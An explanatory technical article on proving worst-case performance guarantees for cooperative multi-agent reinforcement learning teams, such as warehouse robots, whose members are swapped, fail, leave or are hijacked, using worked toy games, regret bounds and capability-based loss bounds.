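# Worst-case performance guarantees for cooperative multi-agent AI teams whose members change unpredictably

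## Cooperative learning teams and the ways their members change

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot, a vehicle, a game character or a program. Engineers have tried the approach on path planning, voltage control in power grids and driving (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment*, 2023). In most of this work, they train a fixed team and then run the same team.

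The members of real teams change. A member breaks down, a supplier ships a different model, or an intruder takes control of a machine, and the remaining members keep behaving as they learned to with their previous teammate. Anyone responsible for such a team will want to know whether a proof made before deployment can guarantee a minimum level of performance under every change within stated limits. A minimum proved in this way is called a certificate.

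### A team of warehouse robots

One example of a cooperative team is the Multi-Robot Warehouse, a simulated test environment that Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues released in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020). Each robot moves over a grid of shelves, where it must find a requested shelf, carry it to a workstation and put it back. It can move forward, turn, and load or unload, and it sees only a 3×3 block of cells. The robots earn a reward only when one of them delivers a requested shelf, and they all receive the same reward. The version in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) has an 11×10 grid and 32 shelves, two of them on request at any time. Real fleets are much larger. Amazon Robotics trained the models in *DeepFleet* (2025) on movement data from hundreds of thousands of robots.

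The standard mathematical model of such a task is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Amato (2024) sets out in full in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*. Its state $s$ is a complete description of the warehouse at one moment, including each robot's position and orientation, the locations of the shelves and workstations, and which shelves are on request. No robot sees the state; robot $i$ receives only an observation $o_i$. All robots then act simultaneously, and their actions form a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. A transition function gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and the joint action, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns the team a single number.

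An episode is one run of the task, and the horizon $H$ is its length in steps. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a delivery after 100 steps is worth about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one.

Because a single observation shows so little, robots need memory. A robot's history $h_i$ is the record of what it has seen and done so far, and its policy $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each action after each history. (A policy that reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse, Amato warns.) The joint policy $\pi$ contains one policy for each robot, and the quantity that training tries to raise is the expected team return:

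$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Finding the joint policy with the highest $J$ is infeasible for all but very small problems. Suppose each robot has two actions and two possible observations. Over three steps, it has $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies. Over five steps, it has $2^{31}$, more than two billion, and the search must also consider how these combine with every teammate's policies. Practical methods therefore produce policies that seem good but are not proven to be the best for the team they were trained in, let alone to do well in another.

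### Training together and learning conventions

The simplest way to train a team is to let each robot learn alone, treating the others as part of the environment. The dominant method, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, an algorithm may use information that no robot will have once deployed: the full state, everyone's actions, even the other robots' policies. Often it trains a critic, a network that estimates the team's return from this wider view, and uses the estimate to judge whether each robot's action helped. At deployment the engineers discard the critic, and each robot acts on its own history. Amato traces the idea back through the planning literature to team decision theory in the 1950s, and notes that nobody seems to have defined it formally.

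The objective $J(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ measures how well the policies perform together. It has no term for the performance of $\pi_1$ when someone else's policy replaces $\pi_2$, so training does not optimize that performance, and it can be very low.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows how this happens with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. Two agents that train together soon settle on a lever, say the fourth, and score 1 every time. Another pair, trained separately, may settle on the seventh and score just as well. But a player from one pair scores zero with a player from the other, and the expected score with a stranger who has settled on a lever at random is 0.1.

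The choice of the fourth lever is a convention. *ConventionPlay* (2026) formally defines conventions as a collection of subsets that together cover the space of policies, such that knowing which subsets two agents belong to is enough to tell whether they will earn a high return together. The paper uses languages as its example. The subsets may overlap, since an adaptive agent can speak English with one partner and French with another. In the warehouse, a convention might be that robots going north keep to the left aisle, although the reward function gives no advantage to left over right, or that a robot which pauses at a crossing is giving way.

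Researchers detect conventions by comparing two scores. The self-play score is the return agents earn with the partners they trained with, and the cross-play score is the return they earn with agents from separate training runs. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, where players cannot see their own cards and rely on hints from each other, agents trained with one of the methods Hu and colleagues examined averaged 23.97 points out of 25 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

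Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, trains an agent with partners whose view of the game has been randomly relabelled without changing the rules, so that arbitrary choices no longer help. If one of the ten levers scores only 0.9 instead of 1, an agent trained by Other-Play pulls that lever, because it is the only one that a stranger trained the same way can single out. The agent scores 0.1 less than it could with a partner it had trained with, but it avoids an expected score of about 0.11 with a stranger.

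Only some tasks lead separately trained agents to form incompatible conventions. The driving agents in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) did about as well with partners from other training runs as with partners from their own, perhaps because the road layout already determines much of what a convention would cover. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks on which separately trained teams clash, and had to rule out four candidates because the effect was too weak. A designer therefore cannot assume that conventions will be harmless or harmful on any given task.

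### Five kinds of change

Replacement is the mildest of five changes that a certificate may have to cover. The typical problem is that the newcomer, though competent and sharing the team's goal of making deliveries, follows different conventions.

When agents join or leave a team, the length of an agent's observation changes with the number of teammates, but many neural networks accept only inputs of a fixed length. The remaining agents may also need new roles, as Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) point out in *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork*.

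A member that fails, unlike one that leaves, usually stays where it is. A robot that stops in a narrow aisle can reduce deliveries more than one that leaves the floor. Breakdowns are common. For example, when a reporter for Fortune (2024) arrived to tour a new Amazon warehouse near Nashville, one of its robotic systems was down, which delayed the tour.

In an adversarial takeover, a member keeps acting but may take any action, including the most harmful one available. Researchers usually call such a member Byzantine, a term borrowed from distributed computing. It can block the aisle at the worst moment or carry off the shelf a teammate is about to collect.

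Adaptation is a subtler kind of change, in which a member's behaviour shifts during the task in response to what it sees, including what its teammates do. The member's policy need not change, because a policy in a Dec-POMDP already maps whole histories to actions. But adaptation makes it unsafe to assume that a partner seen working with one team will behave the same way with another.

| Change | What it alters | Between episodes | Within an episode |
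|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | One member's policy, for another that also seeks a high team return | Yes, the usual case in research | Yes, if operators swap a member during the task |
| Arrival or departure | The number of members | Yes | Yes, possibly without notice |
| Failure | The actions or sensors a member still has | Yes, if it starts the episode broken | Yes |
| Adversarial takeover | One member's policy, for any policy whatever | Yes | Yes |
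| Adaptation | A member's behaviour, in response to events | No: learning between episodes amounts to replacement | Yes |

*PLATO* (2026) instead distinguishes three kinds of openness: agent openness, where members come and go; task openness, where the jobs change; and frame openness, where a member's goals, preferences or capabilities change. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025) adds that frame changes can be temporary or permanent. Frame openness is too broad a category for a certificate because it includes both a robot with a dead motor and a hijacked robot, and the harm a robot with a dead motor can do is much easier to bound.

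When a team changes matters as much as how it changes. If members change only between episodes, each episode has one fixed joint policy, and the designer has to bound $J$ for every team that might form. If a member changes within an episode, the newcomer starts in a state the old team produced and lacks the history its teammates share. There are also more cases to cover. For given newcomers, one swap in a 500-step episode can happen at any of 500 steps, and two swaps at different steps can happen in 124,750 ways.

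### Ad hoc teamwork

Ad hoc teamwork is the research field closest to these problems. In 2010, Peter Stone and colleagues posed it as the formal challenge of building one agent that can cooperate well with teammates it has never met, on a task to which all of them can contribute. According to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* by Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), the field assumes that the agent has had no chance to coordinate with its teammates beforehand, that it cannot change their policies, and that they are collaborative. Teammates may also have private aims, provided these do not conflict with the common task.

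Assuming that all teammates collaborate excludes Byzantine members. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) argues that an agent among people with varied goals should not assume that everyone it meets is a collaborator. Experiments tend to narrow the problem further by using teammates that follow simple hand-written rules or frozen, pre-trained policies. Most early work also kept the number and types of teammates constant throughout an episode. Rahman and colleagues dropped that restriction in what they call open ad hoc teamwork, where teammates enter or leave between time steps.

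Ad hoc teamwork puts a single agent under the designer's control. A warehouse operator more often controls several, and N-agent ad hoc teamwork, which Wang and colleagues introduced, covers that case. Their example has robots from company A and company B, and a box that takes three robots to lift. Before each episode a sampling procedure $X$ forms a team of $M$ members, of which $N$ come from the controlled set $C$ and the rest from the uncontrolled set $U$. The designer chooses the parameters $\theta$ of the controlled policies to achieve

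$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim X(U,\,C(\theta))}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step. With $N = 1$ this is ad hoc teamwork, and with no strangers it is ordinary cooperative learning. The designer has no say over $X$, and the strangers are again assumed not to work against the team.

Using several copies of a good ad hoc agent does not solve the larger problem. In a small game of theirs, three players each pick 0 or 1, and the team wins if the sum is exactly 1. Strangers each pick 1 with probability 1/3. A single controlled player with two strangers wins 4/9 of the time whatever it picks, so it learns nothing from training as the only controlled player. Two controlled players using the same policy with one stranger win at most 4/9 of the time. But if one controlled player always picks 0 and the other always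 picks 1, the team wins whenever the stranger picks 0, which is 2/3 of the time.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, take this further by splitting a team's value into contributions from every possible group of members. Some groups contain only controlled agents, and the rest include at least one stranger. In a team of five with two strangers, 24 of the 31 groups include a stranger, and a method that ignores those groups treats an open team as if it were closed. They too aim for a high expected return over the teams drawn by the sampling procedure.

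### Averages, tests and certificates

A high expected return over sampled teams can hide a particular team that does terribly. In the game with the bits, suppose the stranger picks 1 with probability $u$. The pair that always plays 0 and 1 wins with probability $1-u$, which is 2/3 against the expected stranger but zero against a stranger who always picks 1. If the second controlled player tosses a fair coin instead, the team wins half the time for every value of $u$. No pair can guarantee more than that. The pair's bits must sum to 0 to win with a stranger who always picks 1, and to 1 to win with a stranger who always picks 0, and the probabilities of these two sums cannot both exceed one half.

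So the pair with the better average has a guaranteed return of zero, and the pair with the worse average has a certificate of 1/2 (which is also the game's security value, the best floor any policy can reach). In general a certificate has the form

$$J(\pi_C, \mu) \ge b \quad \text{for every } \mu \in P$$

where $\pi_C$ stands for the controlled policies, $\mu$ for the behaviour of the other members, $P$ for the stated partner set and $b$ for the proved bound. The words "for every" separate it from an average. They also separate it from a test, which tries some members of $P$ and reports how they did. A hundred trial games with strangers who pick 1 a third of the time would probably show the fixed pair winning about two thirds of them, and would reveal nothing about the stranger who ruins it.

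Papoudakis and colleagues report average returns over five training runs with a 95% confidence interval, which measures uncertainty about the average, not performance with the worst teammate. Averages can hide weak agents even in a careful cross-play study. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, built 22 implementations of Other-Play for a game called Yokai and discarded the 11 that played too poorly with their own partners. Among the rest, agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one, which is decent evidence that rewriting the code does Other-Play little harm in this game. Yet in one implementation, three of the eight training runs produced noticeably weaker agents, and the scores of individual pairs fell into separate clusters.

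A certificate can be vacuous, meaning true but no more informative than the range of possible returns. For example, the warehouse reward is never negative, so every team is guaranteed at least zero deliveries. A certificate also depends on the partner set. If the designer knows that the stranger in the bit game picks 1 at most 40% of the time, the fixed pair has a certificate of 0.6, which beats the coin. But if a stranger picks 1 more often than that, the certificate no longer applies, and the chance of winning can fall to zero.

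## Stating the guarantee: what is bounded and which changes are allowed

In the bit game, the certificate depended on the partner set. Other choices in the wording of a guarantee matter as much, as the following loading task shows. Each robot in a team lifts a heavy crate, carries a small parcel or idles. If at least two robots lift, the team earns 1. Otherwise, it earns 0.1 for each robot carrying a parcel.

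Three healthy robots can earn 1 if all three lift the crate, or if two lift it while the third carries a parcel. Both plans score the same under the training objective, but their outcomes can differ if an intruder takes over one robot. Under the first plan, the other two still raise the crate, so the team earns 1 whatever the hijacked robot does. Under the second, if the intruder controls one of the lifters, the team is left with one lifter and one parcel carrier and earns 0.1.

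| Plan | No Byzantine robot | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lift | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two lift, one carries | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All carry | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Each entry is a guaranteed return, the lowest expected return over every choice of which robots change and everything they might then do.

### The claim as a formula

Let $B$ be the set of changed members, $\mu_B$ their behaviour, and $\pi_{-B}$ the policies of the others. If up to $k$ members may change, the guaranteed return of a joint policy $\pi$ and the security value are

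$$W_k(\pi) = \min_{|B|\le k}\; \min_{\mu_B}\; J(\pi_{-B}, \mu_B), \qquad v_k = \max_{\pi} W_k(\pi)$$

A certificate is a proof that $W_k(\pi) \ge b$ for the policy the designer intends to use. In the crate task, $v_1 = 1$, which the all-lift plan achieves. With two Byzantine robots, the remaining robot earns 0.1 if it carries, but nothing if it lifts while the other two idle. Randomizing earns something in between, so $v_2 = 0.1$.

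Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, define the same two quantities but hold $B$ constant, though hidden from the team, and minimize only over the actions of the members of $B$. A certificate issued before anyone knows which robot will change must also minimize over $B$, which can lower the bound but never raise it.

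The order of "max" and "min" matters because the designer must commit to one policy before the worst-case partner is chosen. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) gives a case where the reverse order would mislead. Two agents each grab one of two objects at the same moment, and they succeed only if they grab different ones. If the partner always grabs the same object, a policy of taking the other one always succeeds. But a single policy that must work with either such partner cannot guarantee success more than half the time, as in the bit game.

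*PRISM-games*, a program that analyses games with chance events, can check such claims, and *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games* (2022) sets out its logic. The formula $\langle\langle C\rangle\rangle R_{\ge x}[\rho]$ holds if the players in $C$ can ensure an expected reward $\rho$ of at least $x$, regardless of the other players' actions. Replacing $R$ with $P$ gives a claim about the probability of an event. For example, $\langle\langle \text{rbt}_1\rangle\rangle P_{\ge p}[F\, g_1]$ in *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) means that robot 1 has a strategy that gets it to its goal with probability at least $p$, whatever robots 2 and 3 do. These formulas state that a good strategy exists, so they concern the security value. For an already trained network, the relevant quantity is $W_k(\pi)$, and a high security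 value is no evidence that the network attains it.

### Expected return or every run

In a team of two, suppose the agent's partner lifts with probability $q$ and otherwise idles. Lifting earns $q$ on average and carrying earns 0.1, so lifting is better on average when $q$ exceeds 0.1. If the designer knows that $q$ is at least 0.5, lifting has a certificate of 0.5. But at $q = 0.5$, lifting earns nothing in half of all runs, whereas carrying earns 0.1 in every run.

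A bound that holds with a stated probability lies between a bound on the expected return and one that holds in every run. Suppose the robots face ten crates in a row, and the partner lifts each with probability at least 0.5 whatever has happened before. Lifting every time then has an expected return of at least 5, and it earns at least 3 with probability at least 0.945. Ten failures in a row can still occur, with probability up to 1 in 1,024, so the bound that holds in every run is zero for lifting, whereas carrying ten parcels always earns exactly 1.

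The expected return is usually the right quantity to bound for a fleet that repeats a task thousands of times, but it is a poor one where a single bad run does lasting harm. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, recommend maximizing worst-case utility when a result below some threshold is unacceptable, and give the example of casualties in surgery. But their worst case is over partners, and they still average over runs with each partner, so surgery would presumably also need a bound on the probability of a bad run.

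### How many members change, and for how long

Game theorists count changes in a related way. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) defines a joint strategy as $t$-immune if no group of up to $t$ players can lower the payoff of the rest, even when its members communicate. All-lift is 1-immune. All-carry is not, since one idle robot cuts its return from 0.3 to 0.2, but it has the higher worst-case return when two robots are Byzantine. Immunity requires that changes never lower the return, while a certificate allows a drop as long as the return stays above $b$.

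Over a long episode, "at most one changed member" could mean one at any moment or one in total. With all-lift over ten crates, the team earns 10 if one robot is Byzantine throughout, or if the fault moves from robot to robot but affects only one at a time. If one robot is Byzantine from the start and a second becomes Byzantine at the sixth crate while the first is still faulty, the guaranteed return is 5. A certificate should therefore state whether $k$ limits the number of members changed at any moment or over the whole episode.

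Most formal work assumes that the identity of the changed member stays constant, because survivors can then learn from what they see. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, state their assumptions with unusual care. There is one attacker, who picks a victim before the episode and cannot switch. All members act simultaneously, and the healthy ones are not told who has changed. Each member has a hidden type, healthy or Byzantine, and the policy maximizes

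$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\left[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\right]$$

where $\theta$ lists the types, $p$ gives their probabilities, $\hat\pi$ is the attacker's policy and $V_\theta$ is the resulting value.

This objective takes the worst case over what a Byzantine member does but averages over which members are Byzantine, so it is weaker than a certificate. In the crate task, suppose there is a 5% chance that two of the three robots are Byzantine and otherwise all are healthy. All-lift scores 0.95 and all-carry 0.29. All-lift is the better choice under those odds, even though its guaranteed return is zero.

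Li and colleagues have a good reason for using the average. They consider it overly conservative to train each agent as if all its teammates were adversaries, as some earlier methods did, because an attacker is unlikely to control everyone. A crate robot that distrusts both teammates carries a parcel, so three healthy but distrustful robots earn 0.3 instead of 1. In Li and colleagues' method, each agent updates its beliefs about the others during the episode. They prove that, as time goes to infinity, this does at least as well against the worst attacker as relying on the initial odds. Because the result concerns only the limit, it gives no lower bound on performance in a 500-step episode.

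### What the changed member sees and what the survivors know

What the hijacked robot can observe has made no difference so far, because two healthy robots succeed whatever it does. It can matter if the warehouse has two exits and the team earns 1 only when both healthy robots take the crate to the same exit. The hijacked robot can block one of the exits.

If the hijacked robot sees where the healthy robots are heading before it moves, it blocks that exit every time. Lifting then earns nothing, and the best guarantee is 0.2, from two parcels. If it has to move at the same time as the others, the healthy robots can each toss a coin to choose an exit. They agree half the time, and the exit they agree on is open half the time, so the guarantee is 0.25. If they can share one coin toss that the hijacked robot cannot see, they always agree, and the guarantee rises to 0.5.

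Sun and Wang prove general versions of the first two cases. If attackers see the team's planned action before overwriting their part of it, the team always has an optimal deterministic policy. If they cannot see it, the team may need to randomize, as the coin-tossing player did in the bit game. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) analyses the gap between separate coins and a shared one for teams with one common payoff facing a single adversary. When teammates must randomize separately, the value they can guarantee is hard even to approximate.

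A secret coin is difficult to arrange if nobody knows which robot is hijacked. The hijacked robot can also read any coin that all three share, and the guarantee falls back to 0.2. Knowing who has changed can therefore help a lot, because the two survivors can then agree on an exit over a channel that excludes the third.

Being told *that* a change has happened may be worth less. In the earlier example with a single exit and ten crates, a second robot turns Byzantine at the sixth crate. If the survivor is told at once, it switches to parcels and the team's guaranteed return is 5.5. If it isn't told but can see the reward, it loses one crate before switching, and the return is 5.4. If it goes on lifting, the return is 5. Being told adds only 0.1 over seeing the reward because failure in this task is obvious as soon as it happens. The difference would be larger where the reward arrives late,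 as it does for a robot with a long walk to the workstation.

### When a partner has a veto

The crate task with two robots has a low ceiling on what anyone can guarantee. If the partner may idle, the best floor is 0.1, and the reason is general. Suppose the partner set contains some behaviour $\mu_0$ with which no policy can earn more than $v$:

$$J(\pi, \mu_0) \le v \;\text{ for every } \pi \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \min_{\mu \in P} J(\pi,\mu) \le J(\pi,\mu_0) \le v \;\text{ for every } \pi$$

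A larger network, more data or a better algorithm changes only $\pi$, and the inequality holds for every $\pi$. If one partner can veto success, training cannot raise the guaranteed return above what the team earns when that partner uses the veto.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives an example with the same structure. Players sit at a bargaining table, and everyone does best if everyone stays. No coalition of any size gains by leaving, so the arrangement is stable against any number of self-interested defectors. But it is not 1-immune, because a single player who leaves for no good reason harms those who stay. Shared rewards give team members a reason to cooperate, but a broken robot can't respond to those rewards, and a hijacked one may be pursuing a different goal.

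Redundancy can prevent Byzantine robots from blocking the lift. If a crate needs $m$ lifters and $k$ robots may turn Byzantine, a team of $n$ can guarantee the lift exactly when $n - k \ge m$. The policy must also use the spare robots. The plan in which two robots lift and one carries still falls to 0.1 after one takeover, even though a third robot is available.

Some tasks need more redundancy than that. In distributed optimization, agents jointly seek the point that minimizes the sum of their individual cost functions, while up to $f$ of the $n$ agents may report falsehoods. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) cites a proof that the honest agents' exact minimum is recoverable if and only if the costs satisfy $2f$-redundancy. Roughly, any $n-2f$ of the agents must determine the same minimum as $n-f$ of them. The factor of two is needed because an algorithm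 cannot tell which $n-f$ agents are honest. Two candidate groups may share only $n-2f$ members, and both must yield the same answer. In the crate task, the honest robots' lifts count even if nobody identifies them. The paper adds that noise makes exact redundancy difficult to achieve in practice, and proposes a weaker guarantee that allows a bounded error.

The alternative to redundancy is to restrict the partner set. Wang and colleagues do this in ROTATE by admitting only competent partners. A partner is competent if it reaches a return of at least $K$ when paired with its best response, the policy that earns the most with it. In the two-robot crate task, the best response to a partner who lifts with probability $q$ earns $\max(q, 0.1)$. Setting $K = 0.5$ therefore excludes every partner with $q$ below 0.5, so lifting guarantees an expected return of at least 0.5.

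Competent partners do not always make such a strong guarantee possible. Both habitual partners in the two-object game are fully competent, yet no policy guarantees more than 1/2 across the pair. A partner can also be competent at the start of an episode and useless later. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef in a narrow corridor kitchen that cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. The best response to this chef is to keep a distance, so that it never stops. If a newcomer steps too close, the kitchen is blocked and no policy can complete a dish for the rest of the episode.

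Villin and colleagues impose a milder restriction, which they call non-degeneracy. For every group of partners, at least two policies must earn different returns. This rules out partners who cancel everything the team does, so there is always something to learn, but it still allows a partner to hold a veto. The idle partner in the crate task satisfies the condition because carrying earns 0.1 and lifting earns nothing.

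### Return or regret

When the set includes every partner from $q = 0$ to $q = 1$, the policy with the highest guaranteed return always carries parcels. Even with a partner who always lifts, it carries parcels and earns 0.1 when it could have earned 1. The idle partner determines the minimum, so doing better with other partners doesn't raise the objective. Trained policies show the same tendency. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the policy that Villin and colleagues trained for worst-case return mostly defected. In ROTATE's comparisons, this kind of training did worst among the baselines where coordination was essential, and best of all the methods where cooks could work alone.

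Bounding regret is the usual answer. Here the benchmark is the best response to the partner actually present:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \mu) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \mu) - J(\pi, \mu)$$

Wang and colleagues point out that minimizing average regret over a known distribution of partners selects the same policies as maximizing average return, because the benchmark does not depend on $\pi$. The two objectives can select different policies when the worst case replaces the average. A crate robot that lifts with probability $p$ has a regret of $0.1p$ with a partner who never lifts and $0.9(1-p)$ with one who always does. Its worst-case regret over these two partners is smallest at $p = 0.9$, where the two regrets are equal.

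| Policy | Return if the partner never lifts | Return if the partner always lifts | Guaranteed return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Always lift | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Lift 90% of the time | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Minimizing worst-case regret restores cooperation but lowers the guaranteed return to 0.01. Whether that is a good trade depends on what such a low return would mean in practice. The trade-off is milder when there are repeated crates. Over ten crates, a robot that lifts until a lift fails and carries from then on earns 10 with a willing partner and at least 0.9 with any partner, while a robot that only carries earns 1.

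Using regret also removes hopeless partners from the comparison, because every policy has zero regret with a partner that ruins all policies equally. For the same reason, a bound on regret alone does not guarantee any particular return. Guaranteeing a return also requires a competence condition, namely that the best response to each partner in the set earns at least $K$. If regret never exceeds $r$, the return is then at least $K - r$.

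Measuring regret requires a best response for every partner. Villin and colleagues warn that computing these becomes taxing as the number of partner groups or the difficulty of the task grows, so researchers usually train approximate ones. These are often good enough for training but not for a certificate, because a trained best response that falls short of the true optimum makes regret look smaller than it is. In ROTATE's evaluation, Wang and colleagues took the benchmark for each teammate from a trained best response and raised it whenever another policy beat it. A proof needs an upper limit on the return any policy could earn with that partner. The highest possible return is always a valid limit, though using it may make the regret bound vacuous.

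The term "regret" does not specify the benchmark. Sun and Wang's "security regret" is the gap between the security value and the guaranteed return of the policy in use, summed over episodes. In the two-robot crate task, a policy that always carries has zero security regret but a regret of 0.9 against the best response to a willing partner.

A correct bound on worst-case regret can still leave open how well a policy performs outside the worst cases. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that trains on mazes. Two of the mazes look identical but have the goal on opposite sides, with a reward of 1 for the right turn and −1 for the wrong one. The agent can only guess between them, so its worst-case regret cannot go below 1. In the ordinary mazes, its regret is at most 0.9. A policy that fails every ordinary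 maze therefore has the same worst-case regret as one that solves them all. The paper proposes keeping the behaviour that attains the bound in the hardest cases, then minimizing the worst regret over the remaining cases, and repeating until none are left.

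## Bounding the loss when members are swapped, added or removed

An operator who replaces one robot with a slightly slower one expects to lose only a few deliveries. Subtracting a proven upper bound on the loss from the old team's certified return gives a certified return for the new team. This approach suits the milder changes (replacement, arrival and departure) and requires a measure of how much the new team differs from the old.

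Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, base that measure on what each member is able to do.

### Capabilities and influence

Each member $i$ has a capability vector $c_i$ with $d$ entries, such as speed, strength and accuracy, and an influence weight $w_i$. The entries of each vector sum to 1, and so do the weights of the whole team. Rewards and transitions are linear in both:

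$$R(s) = \sum_i w_i \sum_{j=1}^{d} c_{ij} R_j(s), \qquad P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_i w_i \sum_{j=1}^{d} c_{ij} P_j(s' \mid s,a)$$

Here $R_j$ and $P_j$ are the rewards and transition probabilities that would hold if every member had only capability $j$. The environment behaves as if, at every step, it drew a member with probability equal to that member's influence, drew one of that member's capabilities, and changed state according to that capability. A robot with influence 1/4 would therefore be drawn in a quarter of the steps on average.

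The entries are shares that sum to 1, so no robot can be worse than another at everything. To describe a worn-out robot, the designer has to add an entry for incapacity.

The analysis assumes that every member sees the full state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the task continues indefinitely, so the highest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose a newcomer takes over member $i$'s influence and differs from it by at most $\epsilon$ in each capability. Then the optimal returns $V^*$ of the two teams satisfy

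$$|V^*_{\text{new}} - V^*_{\text{old}}| \le K w_i \epsilon, \qquad K = \frac{r + \gamma d V_{\text{mid}}}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}$$

where $r$ is the reward scale (the largest sum of the $|R_j(s)|$ in any state) and $V_{\text{mid}}$ is half the old team's highest optimal return from any state. If the newcomer also has more or less influence than its predecessor, a second term accounts for that.

Suppose a team has four robots with equal influence, three capabilities, a reward scale of 1 and a capability change of 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the highest possible return is 10, so $V_{\text{mid}}$ is at most 5 and $K$ is at most $14.5/0.09$, or about 161. Multiplying by $w_i\epsilon = 0.025$ gives a loss of at most about 4.0. If the team's optimal return was 10 before the swap, it is therefore guaranteed to be at least about 6 afterward.

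For the same robots and the same swap, but with the weight on later rewards changed to $\gamma = 0.99$, the same calculation gives a loss of at most 378. This bound is vacuous because no team can lose more than 100.

### Re-planning or keeping the old policy

The substitution bound compares two optimal returns, so it assumes that the new team uses its best joint policy. If the team keeps its old policy instead, Mahajan and colleagues prove that its return is at most $2Kw_i\epsilon$ below the new optimum, which is twice the substitution bound. In the example with $\gamma = 0.9$, this limit is 8.1 out of 10.

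The doubled figure bounds regret relative to the re-planned optimum. The proof adds the gap between the new and old optima to the gap between the old optimum and what the old policy earns with the new member. Only the second gap, which is at most $Kw_i\epsilon$, is needed to certify a minimum return. If the old team earned 10 and this bound is 4, its policy still earns at least 6 after the swap without any re-planning.

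The bound also applies to policies that are not optimal, which matters because trained networks rarely are. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, treat the general case, in which one fixed policy runs in two environments with slightly different rewards and transitions. A designer who has a proved return for a trained network in the old team can subtract the loss from that figure without needing to know the old team's optimum.

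### Removal, addition and errors in the model

When a member leaves, the model scales up the influence of the remaining members until it sums to 1 again. The loss depends on how far the departing member's capabilities were from the weighted average of the others. When a member joins, the loss depends on how far the newcomer's capabilities are from the existing average. Both results bound the size of the change in optimal return without indicating its direction, so a helpful newcomer and a harmful one can have the same bound.

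| Change | Bound | Example | $\gamma=0.9$, maximum 10 | $\gamma=0.99$, maximum 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution, with re-planning | $K w_i \epsilon$ | Influence 1/4, change 0.1 | 4.0 | 378 |
| Substitution, old policy against new optimum | $2K w_i \epsilon$ | The same | 8.1 | 755 |
| Removal, with re-planning | $K w_i \times$ gap | Influence 1/4, gap 0.1 | 4.0 | 378 |
| Addition, with re-planning | $K w_i \times$ gap | Influence 1/5, gap 0.1 | 3.2 | 302 |
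| Misestimated capabilities | $2K \epsilon$ | Every member misjudged by 0.1 | 32 | 3,020 |

Misjudging capabilities increases the bound substantially because the errors of all members count, and their influence sums to 1. The bound falls below the maximum return only if the designer knows every capability to within about 0.03 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.003 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The removal bound can miss the loss from a real departure, as the two-robot crate task shows. Two identical robots can earn 1 together, but one alone earns at most 0.1. When one leaves, the bound on the loss is zero because the remaining robot has the same capabilities. The proof models a departure by setting the departing agent's influence to zero but keeps its action in the joint action $a$, so both robots can still lift the crate in the model of the smaller team. The bound therefore covers a real departure only if the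 missing robot's actions would have made no difference, which a designer has to check separately.

If rewards and transitions are only approximately linear, with errors of at most $\hat\epsilon_R$ and $\hat\epsilon_P$, the loss grows by at most

$$\frac{2(\hat\epsilon_R + \gamma \hat\epsilon_P V_{\text{mid}})}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}$$

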